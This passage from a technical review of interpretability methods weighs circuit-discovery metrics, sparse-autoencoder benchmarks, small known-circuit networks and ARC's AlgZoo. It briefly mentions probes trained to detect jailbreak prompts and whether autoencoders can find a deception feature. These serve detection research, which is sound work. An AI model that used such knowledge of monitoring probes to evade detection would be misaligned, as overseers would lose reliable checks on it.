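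By this score, the leader's circuits resemble the full models even less than random edge circuits do, which average about 0.72. The comparison is rough because the circuits contain different kinds of parts. Arora and colleagues might also have released other circuits if they had been aiming for a low CMD. Still, a reader who saw only the CPR column would think the field's ability to find circuits had almost tripled in one step.

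### Removing the circuit instead of keeping it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also object that faithfulness doesn't show whether the full model needs the circuit. They measure this with a score called *kill*, which in the notation used for faithfulness is

kill = [F(M) − F(M without C)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

A kill of 1 means that removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every candidate part. A circuit could score 1 just by including parts that all tasks depend on, so another score, *net*, subtracts the average damage to other tasks. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, a version of integrated gradients matched the strongest methods on kill for four of five tasks. But its net score was negative on three tasks, meaning that removing the parts it selected for each of those tasks damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the task itself.

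JuntaLearner beat Matryoshka attribution on kill and net across the MIB pairs, partly because it trains by patching the circuit itself, as kill does. Matryoshka attribution trains by patching everything else, as faithfulness does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced kill and net together with JuntaLearner. Some of the tests also used as few as 17 pairs of prompts. The CMD result is more convincing because MIB's designers chose that score. On Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own summary of faithfulness, which gives more weight to small circuits, Matryoshka attribution did better.

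They also show that changing the summary score can easily reverse a ranking. One circuit family on Qwen3 recovers the behaviour from the smallest sizes onwards. A second recovers none of it until the circuit contains about 1% of the parts, and then overshoots. The second family scores better on both of MIB's measures, with a CPR of 1.01 against 0.94 and a CMD of 0.05 against 0.06. On the summary score that favours small circuits, the first family scores better, by 0.76 to 0.59.

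Faithfulness scores can be misleading even when the circuits are the same size and come from the same method. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran several discovery methods from 30 random starting points per task and compared the resulting circuits on new prompts. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score was sometimes the worse one. In one setting, which replaced activations with zeros, choosing the higher-scoring circuit in those misranked cases lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. MIB substitutes counterfactual activations, so the loss there could differ.

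### Old models and given hypotheses

MIB's largest model has 8 billion weights, and another, GPT-2, dates from 2019. Keeping the models fixed makes a score from October 2026 comparable with one from 2025, but researchers can't tell from these scores whether their methods work on the systems people use now. Even if MIB added a closed model such as Claude, outside researchers couldn't submit results for it, because attribution methods need access to gradients and activations.

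The tasks are also unusually convenient because each has a short correct answer and a natural counterfactual prompt with a different answer, so a single logit difference captures the behaviour. For a page of legal advice, it is much less clear which logit difference to measure or which altered prompt to patch from.

In the variable track, the organisers also supply the hypothesis. Competitors look for the carry because the benchmark's procedure has one, and a method would get no credit for revealing an unexpected way of adding numbers. Supplying the hypothesis also makes failures ambiguous. When DAS predicts Llama's answers correctly in only 65% of carry tests at the best layer, the search may have missed the right directions, or Llama may not compute a separate carry.

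## Evidence from scoring sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders did poorly on MIB even though researchers had been publishing improved designs since 2023. Researchers had mostly measured the improvements with two scores that take minutes to compute and require no labelled data or human judges.

### The training objective and its two scores

The basic autoencoder takes a list of activations x and computes

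h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

Here h is the long list of features, x̂ is the reconstruction of the activations, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Training adjusts the weights (W₁ and W₂) and the offsets (b₁ and b₂) to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the entries in h, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

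The first score, L0, is the average number of nonzero entries in h. Researchers usually aim for between 20 and 200, out of a dictionary of thousands or tens of thousands. The second score measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its real activations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define it as

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. Suppose these are 2, 2.4 and 10. The autoencoder then recovers (2.4 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 95% of the loss. This sounds nearly perfect, but a rise from 2 to 2.4 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability than before. The percentage is high because replacing the activations with zeros does so much damage.

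A new design usually counts as an improvement if it recovers more of the loss at the same L0. Neither score depends on what the features mean. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reach an L0 of 1 with perfect reconstruction by using a separate feature for every possible list of activations, though this would explain nothing.

*Feature absorption* is a more realistic problem. Every pig is a mammal, so a text about pigs should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. The autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by adding the mammal direction to "pig" and making "mammal" respond to all mammals except pigs. This lowers L0 without worsening the reconstruction, but anyone who relies on the "mammal" feature will miss texts about pigs. Such gaps can be hard to predict. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might respond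 to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations with known features. They made each activation by adding together about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained four autoencoder designs with the correct dictionary size and L0. They counted a feature as found if its cosine similarity to a direction in the dictionary was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them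 among the most common.

The artificial test may exaggerate the failure, because the autoencoders explained only 71% of the variation in it, while the same researchers' autoencoders explained about 85% on a real language model. The test still shows that one design can find about five times as many true features as another with the same reconstruction score.

### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most new designs were competing only on reconstruction and L0. It has eight evaluations.

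| Evaluation | What a good autoencoder should allow |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model predicts text almost as well from the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | A language model can use a feature's description to pick out texts that activate it |
| Sparse probing | One feature, or a few, can identify a labelled concept such as a profession |
| RAVEL | Swapping features makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French |
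| Absorption | The feature for a first letter responds to all words that begin with it |
| Unlearning | Suppressing features removes dangerous knowledge of biology and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal | Deleting gender features repairs a classifier that judges profession partly by gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Deleting the features for one class harms only the probe for that class |

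SAEBench trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types on two language models, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. Scores disagreed most clearly for the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. It recovered less of the loss than TopK and BatchTopK at the same L0. Yet on the larger model, Gemma-2-2B, it did best on five of the eight evaluations (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation) in the usual range of L0.

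Larger dictionaries also improved some scores and worsened others. They recovered more of the loss and their features were easier to describe, but absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka. In most designs, deleting a fixed number of features also became less effective at removing a spurious correlation. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that large dictionaries split a broad concept into many narrow ones. They advise against combining the eight scores because any weighting would be arbitrary.

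Some of these evaluations have turned out to be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the scores in SAEBench, software that Chanin had helped to build. In one test, Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The targeted probe perturbation score with 50 deleted features averaged 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With 500 features deleted, this score and the spurious correlation removal score both fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one.

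Chanin also used artificial activations with 16,384 known features and built a perfect autoencoder from those features. It ranked below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders on spurious correlation removal at the metric's standard setting. Scores on targeted probe perturbation, also at its standard setting, had almost no correlation with how closely an autoencoder's directions matched the true ones. Chanin recommends abandoning both metrics.

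Two of Matryoshka's five wins were on these scores, so the SAEBench result is weaker than it first appeared. The wins on RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption remain, although Chanin did not audit absorption. Designers face a harder problem because most improvements are small. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoders from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Researchers can therefore measure small changes in reconstruction precisely, but they can't tell whether most of those changes improve the features.

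### Steering and detection in AxBench

Other researchers tried to avoid these problems by setting tasks that people might want done anyway and testing methods that don't use autoencoders as well. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used the published labels of autoencoder features as a source of concepts, taking 500 for each of two layers in two Gemma models. Each method had to detect a concept in a text and, separately, steer the model into including it in answers to unrelated requests.

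The score for detection is the AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency (f), for following the request (r) and for including the concept (c). The overall score is

3 / (1/f + 1/r + 1/c)

which is 0 if any rating is 0. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the request therefore gets nothing. These are averages over the two models and their layers.

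| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
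| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The difference of averages is a simple method in which the researcher subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the autoencoders at both detection and steering. The supervised methods had an advantage, because they learned from 144 labelled examples per concept and the ordinary autoencoder feature used none. When Wu and colleagues used those examples to choose a better feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Many of the original failures were evidently due to bad feature labels rather than missing features. But counting words, without looking inside the model, was almost as good at detection, and choosing better features did not improve steering.

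Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels were partly responsible for the poor results. Jørgensen and Hansen followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) by labelling features with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. These features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench for several of the sites, though prompting was still better.

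This shows that some autoencoder features have the effects that their labels suggest. It is less useful as a comparison of methods, because Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features that had the clearest labels, whereas a user usually starts with a concept and needs to find a feature for it. They also compared their results on the new concepts with LoRA's score on the original ones. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that these were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for research than for products.

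### Probing with and without autoencoders

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoders help people train probes. If an autoencoder's features correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn a false pattern than one that uses all the activations, especially when the training data are poor. The team collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, and made the task harder by supplying few examples, unbalanced examples or wrong labels.

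They imagined a researcher who tries five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, and uses whichever does best on validation data to classify new data. If autoencoder probes contribute anything, adding them to the options should raise the final score. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Adding the probes brought no meaningful gain with scarce or unbalanced data either. When labels were wrong, validation data couldn't guide the choice, so they compared the probes directly with logistic regression, which did better.

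Autoencoder probes also tended to do worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but this dropped to 0.64 on a French translation of the same text. The feature didn't activate on the French phrase at all. Its label would have seemed right to anyone who checked it only in English.

Anthropic researchers had previously reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it with a weak baseline. Their autoencoder probes, which read only the last token, beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when they let the autoencoder probes use the whole text. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text, so most of the apparent gain came from reading more tokens.

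They also compared how well eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024 worked for probing. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, even though reconstruction had improved over more than a year.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results for detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which used jailbreaks (tricks to get a model to comply). The hardest test had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some harmless prompts also looked harmful, such as requests only for synonyms of the words in a dangerous request.

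An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on this test. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse. Probes that used about 20 features were almost perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. Its score was less than 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

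Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the autoencoder had failed to find the concept of harmful intent or the model has no single concept of that kind. They lowered the priority of autoencoder research, citing this result and other negative findings, including those from AxBench and from Kantamneni and colleagues.

### What defenders say autoencoders are for

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that these probing experiments test the wrong thing. He argued that even an autoencoder that broke activations into perfectly understandable concepts, with nothing missing, might not give better probes. The DeepMind team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, and they may not, however good the autoencoder is. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own work. One of the DeepMind researchers replied to Marks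 that slightly worse results would have been acceptable, but such a clear gap suggests the autoencoder has missed the right concepts.

Another participant in the exchange with Marks questioned the use of "harmful intent" as the target. People defined the concept and labelled the examples, so a probe trained on those labels will find the direction that best fits the human definition. The model may use a slightly different concept, and an autoencoder that found the model's version would score lower than the probe. A fairer test would compare how well each method predicts what the model does next, such as whether it refuses.

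The most common defence of autoencoders is that, unlike probes, they can reveal things nobody thought to look for. For example, in an early version of the DeepMind team's data, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that only the harmless set contained questions, and they removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the methods. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned these differences and done worse on new prompts.

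Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. One feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text led them to suspect that many sentences in CoLA, a grammar dataset, had the wrong labels. In another dataset, they used a punctuation feature to find that AI-written text more often ended with a full stop. But they could also find both problems with ordinary logistic regression, in the second case by running the classifier on a large body of text and seeing where it responded most. Autoencoders can still separate many clues at once, and websites already provide descriptions of their features. Both are convenient, but neither shows that autoencoders can discover things that simpler methods can't.

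Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering unexpected problems, and sees more value in correcting a known problem without the data normally needed to do so. Suppose that in every available biography, the men have one profession and the women another. A classifier trained on these biographies to predict profession may rely on gender instead, and none of the examples would reveal this. A researcher who can interpret the classifier's features can still delete the ones for gender. Marks and colleagues had demonstrated this with sparse autoencoders, and their work inspired the spurious correlation score in SAEBench. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, which Marks accepts as evidence that the task was easier than it had seemed. The argument would still apply to concepts that don't correspond to particular words, but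 it needs an example involving such a concept.

### Whether the features belong to the model

Even useful features might reflect the text or the autoencoder's training more than what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and reported that these autoencoders also found interpretable features. Adebayo and colleagues had used the same control for saliency maps. A random transformer has learned nothing, but it still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Texas" even though the model has no knowledge of Texas. A readable feature is therefore weak evidence of a learned concept. Trained models may also have features that random ones lack, but a readability score alone would not reveal this difference.

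The 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues reversed the experiment by keeping the trained language model and making parts of the autoencoder random. One version froze the directions that rebuild the activations at their random starting values, and another let them move only a limited distance from those values. A third froze the weights that determine when each feature responds at random values. If the usual scores detect real features, normal autoencoders should score far better than these.

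| Score | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The differences are small, but the "random" autoencoders were not entirely random, because training could still adjust other parts of them in every version. In the version that limited how far directions could move, they could still turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was originally unrelated. Some of these autoencoders may therefore have learned a good deal. The result is stronger evidence against the scores than against the features, and Korznikov and colleagues mainly present it that way.

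Chanin's audit suggests one reason sparse probing separates autoencoders so poorly. On the artificial activations, a probe that could use 16 entries identified single features with more than 99% accuracy for nearly every trained autoencoder. Yet the autoencoders' average cosine similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the probing score was close to its maximum even when an autoencoder was far from finding the right features.

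A final difficulty is that the features depend on the size of the dictionary. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe experiments in which Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from a larger one into a smaller one. About a third of the larger dictionary's features had no counterpart in the smaller one and added information it had missed. Other features from large dictionaries broke down into simpler ones, as a feature for Albert Einstein might break down into features for physicists and for Germans.

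Lin and Liu conclude that the features may be an arbitrary way of dividing up the activations. The missing third doesn't establish this, since a small map can leave out villages without being arbitrary. The features that break down are more troubling, because they suggest that what counts as a single concept depends partly on the dictionary's size. Changing the random seed also has a large effect, even when the size stays the same. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which repeated training runs shared only about 30% of their features. Failing to find a deception feature in one dictionary therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't represent deception, because a larger dictionary or one from another training run might contain such a feature.

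## Tests on small networks that can be checked in full

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large language model, so nobody can say how many an autoencoder has missed. To avoid this problem, some researchers test their methods on systems small enough that a person can know, or at least work out, everything that happens inside them. The best-known test of this kind used a computer chip instead of a neural network.

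### Neuroscience applied to a chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in nearly identical versions in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced all 3,510 transistors and their connections, and built a simulator accurate enough to run games. Engineers also know how the chip works. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, using registers that hold numbers and an arithmetic unit. The unit's adders consist of logic gates made from transistors.

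Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain whose three behaviours were starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then applied standard neuroscience methods to see whether these would lead to the engineers' description.

They first disabled each transistor in turn, much as interpretability researchers ablate attention heads. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only some of the games, so a careless researcher could have concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. In fact the transistors do basic jobs such as adding, and disabling one stops only the games that need its job.

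The other methods also gave results that were easy to misread. Some transistors switched on much more often at certain brightnesses of the last pixel drawn, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct connection with brightness. Another method tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. When they reduced the activity of the whole chip to six patterns, some closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but knowing about these signals doesn't explain how the chip processes an instruction. None of the methods revealed the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions.

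Jonas and Kording acknowledge that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one sum, instead of running a whole game. Interpretability researchers can often make a model repeat one operation, as Wang and colleagues did by writing sentences that differed only in their names. Jonas and Kording's study is therefore better evidence against collecting data without a hypothesis than against ablation in general. They recommend that neuroscientists try their methods on man-made systems whose workings are known before relying on them to explain brains.

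### Compiling a program into a transformer

The most direct way to get a neural network with known workings is to write its weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Others select positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

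One example program calculates, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. It marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to that position. For the input "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr turns such a program into weights in six steps.

1. It draws a graph of the program's operations and how they depend on one another.
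2. It works out which values each operation can produce.
3. It translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that every value is ready before another part needs it.
5. It joins the parts into one model, reserving separate directions in the residual stream for each variable.
6. It writes out the weights in the format of an ordinary transformer.

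The compiled network for this program holds 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. A single MLP computes the marks, a single attention head averages them, and the other layers do nothing. If a circuit-finding method selects one of these idle layers, it is wrong. Nobody can identify such an error in GPT-2 with the same confidence. Lindner and colleagues also compiled programs that sort numbers and check whether parentheses balance.

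However, compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and they have no superposition, because every variable has its own directions. A method that only looked for nonzero weights might do well on them and be useless on a real model. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored the less important ones in overlapping directions, as trained networks are thought to do. But parts that were entirely zero before compression remain zero afterwards.

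### Training a transformer to follow a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the known program but finds the weights by training. It assigns each step of the program to a part of an ordinary transformer and leaves some parts unassigned. Training uses the interchange interventions described in connection with MIB. For a pair of inputs, the value of one program step on the first input is replaced with its value on the second, and the same is done to the activations of the matching part of the transformer. The transformer is penalised if its output then differs from the program's.

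This leaves a loophole, because the training never touches the spare parts. Suppose that the network should compute 3x + 2, and that the assigned part does so correctly while one spare part adds x and another subtracts it. Every swap of the assigned part gives the right output. But anyone who ablates one of the spare parts will change the answer, and will reasonably conclude that it belongs to the circuit. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they swap the activations of a spare part. The total that training minimises is

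loss = error on the task + error after swapping assigned parts + w × error after swapping spare parts

where w is a number between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. They trained their main networks until, on separate validation data, every swap of an assigned part gave the program's answer and no swap of a spare part changed the output. Without the extra penalty, spare parts often did affect the output.

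Of the 86 networks in the collection, 85 follow RASP programs and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. This version has three steps: one detects the repeated name, one inhibits it and one outputs the other name.

Because the true circuits were known, Gupta and colleagues could compare how well circuit-finding methods recovered them. They scored each method by its AUROC, which here measures how well it separates connections in the true circuit from those outside it. In an earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits found by hand, ACDC had done about as well as *subnetwork probing*, a method that learns which parts of a network it can switch off. On 16 of the InterpBench networks, ACDC was clearly better, and chance alone would produce such a difference with a probability of about 0.0004. If we picked one score at random from each method, ACDC's would be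 higher about 74% of the time. Attribution patching with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, but plain attribution patching did poorly.

### The realism dilemma

The poor result for plain attribution patching shows how hard it is to learn about ordinary models from artificial ones. Attribution patching relies on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because the networks had been trained to perfection. On the ordinary language models in MIB, the plain version did about as well as the one with integrated gradients. The low score on InterpBench may reflect an unusual training method more than a weakness in attribution patching. The MIB results can't settle this, because the correct answers for those models aren't known.

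Furman described the general problem in the 2025 exchange about borrowed habits. Researchers can't be sure that a network trained in the normal way learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the training or the algorithm may be unlike anything in a real model. An InterpBench developer had replied to Furman that building networks with known circuits is still worthwhile, because it replaces many separate doubts about a method with the single problem of making the test network realistic enough. The developer thought a better-executed InterpBench could plausibly help the field make progress, and that researchers could build equivalents for probes and other tools.

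It is hard to say how realistic the current networks are. Gupta and colleagues report that the InterpBench weights they examined have a similar distribution to those of a normally trained network, while compiled weights are mostly zero. When they ablated parts chosen using ACDC in all three kinds of network, the accuracy of the InterpBench networks changed more like that of normally trained networks than the accuracy of compiled networks did. These results are encouraging, but networks with similar weight distributions can run different algorithms, and the ablation comparison depends on ACDC, one of the methods the benchmark is supposed to judge.

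Gupta and colleagues suggest that the intended circuits may not be entirely correct. Only components in the intended circuit affected the output when they replaced activations with averages, but some components outside it did too when they used zeros instead. However, they note that researchers widely regard this second method, zero ablation, as unreliable.

The networks are also tiny, and each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on them, because the networks have too few features for the results to mean much. They consider the collection a minimum standard and argue that a method that fails on it will not work on a state-of-the-art language model. That argument is reasonable if the method fails because it can't find circuits, but not if it fails because of a peculiarity of these networks, such as tiny gradients.

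### Addition on a circle

Other researchers accept the first half of Furman's dilemma. They train a small network normally and then try to work out its algorithm so thoroughly that little doubt remains. Nanda, Chan and colleagues did this in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) for a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, which means that the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 = 37.

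Nobody told the network to use a circle, but it learned to. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, so that going past 112 takes it back to the start automatically. More precisely, it converts the inputs a and b into sines and cosines at several frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, and combines them with identities familiar from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

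sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score close to

score(c) = the sum, over the frequencies, of α × cos(w(a + b − c))

where α is a weight for each frequency. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score. With only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score about 99.8% as much as the right one. The network uses five (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a wrong answer that does well at one of them usually does badly at others.

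Nanda and colleagues supported this account by examining the weights and by replacing parts of the network with their own formulas. The weights from the MLP's neurons to the answers use almost only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. The activations of 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a simple formula with a single frequency, and replacing those activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%.

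They also tested whether the network uses anything else. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, which was already tiny. Removing them raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving every answer equal probability. The account of modular addition is much closer to complete than that of the indirect-object circuit, although 79 neurons fit the formula less well. Researchers have also since offered rival accounts of networks that learn related tasks called group operations.

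### Watching the circuit form

The same network also shows how an explanation can add to a test score. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of these pairs right but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

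Test accuracy suggests that the network learned nothing useful for thousands of passes and then found the algorithm. To check this, Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to define two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the network's output. It falls as the circular algorithm improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. It is low if the network has memorised the answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

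| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The algorithm therefore formed gradually, well before test accuracy rose. Accuracy jumped when the network lost its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, because the circular algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

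The researchers could define these measures only because they knew which five frequencies the finished network would use. They could not have used the measures to predict when the jump would come, and the measures apply only to this task. The analysis also took a great deal of manual work, even though the network had only one layer.

### AlgZoo and the second-largest number

Small trained networks have since become a public exercise. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers a new one each month, except during a summer break, for anyone to reverse-engineer. One of them counts the different symbols in a sequence of ten. Hilton (2026) set a numerical standard for this kind of work in *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights) that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026. Hilton reported that ARC more or less fully understood a network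 with 32 parameters but had failed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

Hilton thinks interpretability researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. One likely reason is that they have not agreed on what full understanding means. ARC proposes that an explanation of a network should amount to a *mechanistic estimate* of how well it performs. Researchers usually measure a network's accuracy by running it on random inputs and counting the correct answers. To make a mechanistic estimate, they instead deduce the accuracy from the weights. If a network chooses among ten options, "10%" is already a mechanistic estimate, but a very crude one.

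*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the difference with a network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. Someone using sampling would infer that the network nearly always outputs 1. Someone using a mechanistic method can count those hundred results, but can't draw conclusions about the remaining inputs without finding a reason in the network's structure. ARC acknowledges that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

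ARC judges an estimate in two ways. One is to compare its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is p, then testing it on N random inputs gives

mean squared error = p(1 − p) / N

The 432-parameter network is 95.3% accurate, and testing it on 10,000 random inputs would typically estimate that figure to within about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method that uses the same amount of computation should do at least as well. Since one estimate could be close by luck, researchers repeat the comparison on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

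Sampling is a demanding baseline because it is simple and works on any network, but it fails when the behaviour of interest is very rare. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can multiply the three probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸, while sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see a single case. An explanation that revealed these conditions would be worth having even though anyone can run the network.

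The other test, *surprise accounting*, asks how many coincidences an explanation leaves unexplained. It measures surprise in bits. A check that could equally well have gone either way costs one bit, and a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 2,048 costs 11, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. The total is

total surprise = surprise in the explanation's own checks + surprise that remains once we have the explanation

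ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is at most the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. That number roughly measures how unlikely it would be to get such a good network by chance.

*AlgZoo* applies both tests to networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and update a short list of activations, h, after each one:

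h(t + 1) = ReLU(A h(t) + B x(t))

Here x(t) is the number just read, A and B are weights, and h starts at zero. After the last number, another set of weights turns h into a score for each position.

| Numbers in the sequence | Entries in h | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's understanding in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Full |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
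| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one, so the smallest network should output the first position when x₁ is greater than x₀ and the second position when x₀ is greater. A perfect version is easy to write by hand. One entry of h ends up as x₁ − x₀ if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the other as x₀ − x₁ under the same rule.

The trained network is slightly less tidy. The possible pairs of inputs form a plane, which the network divides into six wedges. Within each wedge, the score for the second position minus the score for the first is

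difference = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

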